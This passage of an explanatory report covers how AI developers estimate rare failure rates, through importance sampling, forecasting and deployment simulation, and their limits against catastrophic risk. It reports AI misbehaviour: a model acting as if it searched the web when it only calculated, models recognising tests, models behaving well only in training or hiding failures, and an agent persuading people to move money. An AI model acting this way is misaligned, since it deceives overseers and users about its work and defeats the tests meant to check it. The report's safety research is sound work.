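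Their most accurate methods used importance sampling, in which the tester makes the dangerous inputs more common and then corrects for having done so. Suppose a model fails only when a prompt contains a certain rare word, and one prompt in a million contains it. The tester writes 1,000 prompts, half of them with the word, and sees 50 failures. The word is 500,000 times more common in the test than in real use, so the estimated failure rate is

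50/1,000 × 1/500,000 = 1 in 10 million.

Ordinary sampling would have needed tens of millions of prompts, but this method requires the tester to first find the word that causes failures. If a second word also causes failures and never appears in the test, the estimate will be too low, and the tester won't be able to tell from the results.

Wu and Hilton also tried splitting the model's internal state into two parts and recombining the parts from different runs, so that 65,536 runs yield about 4.3 billion artificial ones. This method was less accurate than searching for dangerous inputs, partly because it assumes the two parts vary independently. They still consider it promising, because some triggers may be practically impossible to find. They hope such methods could eventually detect a model that behaves well only in training.

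Many of the raw estimates were zero, which in a safety test would wrongly suggest that there was no risk. Wu and Hilton adjusted the estimates before scoring them, but Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that the adjustment uses the true rates, which would be unknown in practice. Their method divides a rare event into stages. To estimate a chance of 1 in a billion, for example, it could estimate nine successive chances of 1 in 10 and multiply them. It often beat the best earlier method they compared it with when they penalized overestimates and underestimates equally. When they penalized underestimates much more heavily, a method that tends to overestimate did better. All these experiments used models with one to four layers, far smaller than any commercial model, and treated a single token as the failure.

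In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) worked with complete answers from larger models. They made a less safe version of each model, sampled its answers and corrected for the difference between the two versions. With 500 samples, they could estimate harmful-answer rates of about 1 in 10,000, and generally needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary testing. But rewording a request without changing its meaning could shift the rate by several orders of magnitude, so an accurate estimate for one wording is a poor guide to the rate for another.

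In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict how a model would behave when it received far more prompts than the developer had tested. They measured each test prompt's probability of producing a given behavior, then extrapolated from the ten highest probabilities. Suppose the highest probability is 10^−8 among 100 prompts and 10^−4 among 1,000. The exponent has halved, and the method assumes that it will halve again with each further tenfold increase in prompts, which gives 10^−2 for 10,000 prompts and 10^−1 for 100,000.

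Jones and colleagues' forecasts for the most dangerous prompt were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. When they used 900 prompts to predict the results for 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were that close. Some forecasts were off by much more, and about a third of those for misuse were too low. They never extended the trend by more than a factor of 1,000, whereas a developer who tests 1,000 prompts and then serves a billion must extend it by a factor of a million. They also assumed that users would send the same kinds of prompts as the testers.

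OpenAI has checked its forecasts of model misbehavior against real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took conversations that users had with an older model and had a new model write the next reply. They studied about 1.3 million conversations and 20 kinds of misbehavior. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the rate after release, but the worst was too low by a factor of 21. OpenAI expected 1.7 of every 100,000 replies to involve a model using its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something, and the actual rate was 35.2.

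Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million. The chance of missing it is about 90%. They suggest that future versions could deliberately include more of the risky conversations and correct for the overrepresentation, as in importance sampling. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) studies rare events in ten open-weight and two frontier models, but it covers a narrow kind of failure, in which a prompt makes the model consume extreme amounts of computing resources.

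| Work | What it estimates | How far it reaches | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Hilton | One token from a very small model | 1 in a billion | Better than ordinary sampling, but many raw estimates of zero |
| Angell and colleagues | Harmful answers to one request | About 1 in 10,000 with 500 samples | Generally agrees with ordinary sampling |
| Jones and colleagues | The most dangerous of many prompts | Up to 1,000 times as many prompts as in the test | Within a factor of ten 72% of the time |
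| Williams and colleagues | Misbehavior in real conversations | About 1 in 30,000 for new kinds of misbehavior | Usually within a factor of two to five, at worst 21 |

The method that estimated a rate of 1 in a billion did so only for a harmless event in a very small model. For more realistic failures, the lowest rate that anyone has estimated and checked is about 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000.

### Tests that the model recognizes

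All these estimates assume that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use, but a model that can tell the two apart might not. Williams and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own behavior as tests or real use. It labeled 98.9% to 100% of the records from conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. The rate for simulated conversations was much closer to the rate for real ones, which is a strong reason to use simulated conversations.

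Test results are much weaker statistical evidence if the model recognizes that it is being tested. Recognition doesn't prove deception, since the model may still behave exactly as it would otherwise. Suppose a model passes 3,000 tests and suspects in 96% of them that it is being tested. The rule of three gives a maximum failure rate of 1 in 1,000 if suspicion makes no difference to the model's behavior. If it might make a difference, only the other 120 tests count, and the maximum rises to 1 in 40. Even this higher figure assumes that the 120 tests resemble real use and that the model's reasoning reveals every suspicion.

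Even a billion tests that the model detected would show only how it behaves when it detects a test. Wu and Hilton's proposal for finding a model that behaves well only in training depends on a distribution that gives at least some small probability to every situation the model could meet in use. Nobody knows how to construct such a distribution for a model that can browse the web and run programs.

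The trials also stop being representative when something changes after release. Developers replace models every few months, add tools and rewrite instructions, while users find new uses for them. OpenAI found that the rate of a typical kind of misbehavior varied more during the life of one model than from one model to the next, although changes in the model's instructions may explain some of this. Levy and Perl would require a new certificate after every material change. A developer that needs 300 years of use to support a claim about one year would then have to start again with each new version, unless it could show that the old evidence still applied.

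### When the safety argument is wrong

Since testing cannot reach very low rates, a claim of 1 in a billion has to come from a calculation. The calculation could be mistaken. In *Probing the Improbable* (2010), Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg explained how to include that possibility. They were writing about the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, might destroy the Earth, which physicists had judged to be practically impossible. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the safety argument is sound. Then

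P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A).

P(X|A), the probability of X if A is true, is the figure that the safety report calculates. The report usually leaves out the rest.

Suppose the calculated risk is 1 in a billion, the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, and the risk would be 1 in 1,000 if it were wrong. The total is

10^−9 × 0.999 + 10^−3 × 10^−3 ≈ 1.001 × 10^−6,

or about 1 in a million. Almost all of it comes from the chance that the argument is wrong.

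| Calculated risk | Chance that the argument is wrong | Risk if it is wrong | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a trillion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

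A company that lowered its calculated risk from 1 in a billion to 1 in a trillion would gain nothing. It would do better to have a second team check the argument, or to add a safeguard that works even if the argument is wrong.

An argument can fail because its theory is false, its model leaves something out, or someone made an arithmetic error. In 1954 American physicists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield about 6 megatons. They had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not add to the explosion, but it did, and the yield was 15 megatons. Cryptographers check their proofs unusually carefully, yet the flaw in the security proof of OCB2, an encryption method, went unnoticed for 14 years. AI researchers disagree about basic questions such as whether models have goals, so a 1 in 1,000 chance of error in an argument about AI risk would be optimistic.

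People can still defend some small probabilities under the formula. For example, they can be confident that a tossed coin won't destroy the Earth, because they have no reason to expect a catastrophe even if their physics is wrong. The risk if the argument fails matters as much as the chance that it fails. Many experts think this risk is far from negligible for advanced AI.

### Forecasts of catastrophe

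When researchers can't calculate a risk, they can ask experts to estimate it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports a survey that the institute ran in May and June. Experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe, defined as an event that kills at least 10% of the world's population, at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050.

The institute also collects forecasts from four leading AI models and reports the median. In September, the median was 0.01% for the following 12 months, 0.47% by the end of 2030 and 6% by the end of 2050. The forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% for Claude Opus 5 to 7.5% for GPT-6 Astra. Assuming faster AI progress over the next six months, the median forecast for 2030 was about 1.4 times as high.

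Spread evenly over the years to 2050, the experts' 2% is about 1 in 1,200 per year and the models' 6% is about 1 in 390. The event would kill at least 800 million people, so these forecasts can be compared with regulators' limits for industrial accidents, extended to that many deaths.

| Limit | Allowed per year | Experts' forecast | AI models' forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| British maximum for one member of the public | 1 in 10,000 | 0.8 times the limit | 2.6 times |
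| British "broadly acceptable" level for one person | 1 in a million | 80 times | 260 times |
| British line for industrial accidents | 1 in 80 billion | 66 million times | 200 million times |
| Dutch line for industrial accidents | 1.6 × 10^−21 | 5 × 10^17 times | 2 × 10^18 times |

The first two rows assume that exactly 10% of people die, so each person's risk is a tenth of the risk of the event. A deadlier catastrophe would raise those figures. The experts' forecast just meets the British maximum, while the AI models' forecast exceeds it. Both forecasts exceed the two industrial lines by a factor of at least tens of millions.

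Other forecasts are far higher. The AI Futures Project gives 75% for a takeover at full speed, and Yampolskiy gives 99% or more for extinction. These forecasts concern different events and assume different policies, but differences in definition are unlikely to explain most of the gap between 2% and 99%.

Experience won't soon show whether the risk is very small. If no catastrophe happens by 2030, that will be hardly any evidence for favoring an estimate of 1 in a billion over one of 0.3%, because both make that outcome very likely. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that an AI model matched the best human forecasters on its benchmark in July. That is a reason to take the models' forecasts seriously, but the benchmark can only score questions whose answers are now known. Accuracy on ordinary questions doesn't show that a forecaster can tell a risk of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in a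 million.

The forecasts can still be used in Ord and colleagues' formula as a rough estimate of the risk if a safety argument is wrong. If that risk were 1 in 1,200 per year, a company could meet a limit of 1 in 100 million only if its argument had less than a 1 in 80,000 chance of being wrong. The risk if the argument is wrong could be higher than the forecasts, because the experts presumably took into account that some safety measures will work.

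### Risk models and insurance

A risk model of a cyberattack might combine separate estimates of how many groups would attempt one, how likely an AI model is to give a group the skills it lacks, how likely the attack is to get past the defenses, and how much damage would follow. Nuclear engineers have estimated the chance of a meltdown this way since the 1970s.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop of 22 experts to examine how well this works for AI. It found no agreement on what counts as the state of the art, although the European Union's code of practice requires companies to use it. The nuclear method assumes that engineers can list the ways a system may fail. This assumption is a poor fit for a model that does many kinds of work in open-ended settings and can hide its own errors.

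Jackson and colleagues compare two approaches. One builds detailed scenarios and estimates the likelihood and harm of each. The other uses Bayesian networks, diagrams that record how the probability of each step depends on the steps before it. A network can show, for instance, that a group able to break into a power company is more likely to be able to shut down its equipment. Treating those steps as independent would make the attack look less likely than it is. Analysts can also update a network with evidence from tests and incidents, but it requires many probabilities, which experts find difficult to estimate reliably.

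Errors multiply across the steps of a risk model. If there are five steps and each estimate could be wrong by a factor of three, the result could be wrong by a factor of 3^5, or 243, in either direction. Such a model can still show which step matters most. If defenses stop 90% of attacks, raising that to 99% cuts the risk by a factor of ten, whatever the other numbers are.

In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Daniel Carpenter (2026) notes that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks. He proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks, which would produce comparable figures from firms that have no stake in selling AI models. But pricing a given attack mainly means estimating the losses if it happens, and a regulator that limits the probability of a disaster also needs to know how likely one is.

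The premium an insurer charges depends on how likely a loss is. Gabriel Weil, in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, proposes that governments require AI developers to buy liability insurance, so that insurers would risk their own money on their assessments. But Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, describes insurers as withdrawing from AI. Anthropic warned investors that losses from a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover, according to Sellers (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*.

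Even in a thriving insurance market, premiums could help regulators judge the risk of a serious cyberattack but would be little help in judging the risk of human extinction. An insurer with $50 billion loses everything in a $50 billion disaster and can lose no more in a larger one, so it has no financial reason to charge extra for the risk of a larger one.

### What developers can still show

Developers can set a firm upper limit on the rate of a failure that is narrow, frequent enough to measure and possible to recover from. Suppose a coding assistant might delete files without permission. If it completes 3 million tasks without doing so, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 1 in a million per task, at 95% confidence. The developer can choose the tasks at random from real work, check automatically for missing files, and keep counting after release. If the rate turns out to be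 higher, users can restore their files from backups and the developer can correct the estimate.

Comparisons between models need much less evidence than absolute claims. If an old model misbehaves in 100 of a million conversations and a new one in 50 of another million, the difference is about four times what chance would typically produce. If the software that detects misbehavior misses half the cases in both models, the counts fall to 50 and 25, but the new model's count is still half the old one's. In OpenAI's study, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time when the rate of a kind of misbehavior changed by a factor of at least 1.5. A comparison can mislead if the new model is better at hiding its failures, and it doesn't establish whether the better model is safe enough.

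A developer that cannot show that a failure is rare can limit the number of opportunities for it to happen. If each use has probability p of causing the failure, the risk from n uses is at most np, so cutting the number of uses by a factor of 1,000 cuts this maximum by the same factor, even if nobody knows p. For example, a company could offer a model's most dangerous biological abilities to 1,000 approved laboratories instead of 100 million users. This works best against misuse and does little about a flaw that would cause a disaster the first time anyone used the model.

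Developers can also limit what a single failure can do. An AI agent with a bank account that holds $10,000 and has no overdraft cannot spend more than $10,000 from it, however badly the agent behaves. The limit depends on the bank's software, which engineers can test without predicting what the agent will do. The limit covers only that account, and an agent that can write to people could still persuade one of them to send money from another account.
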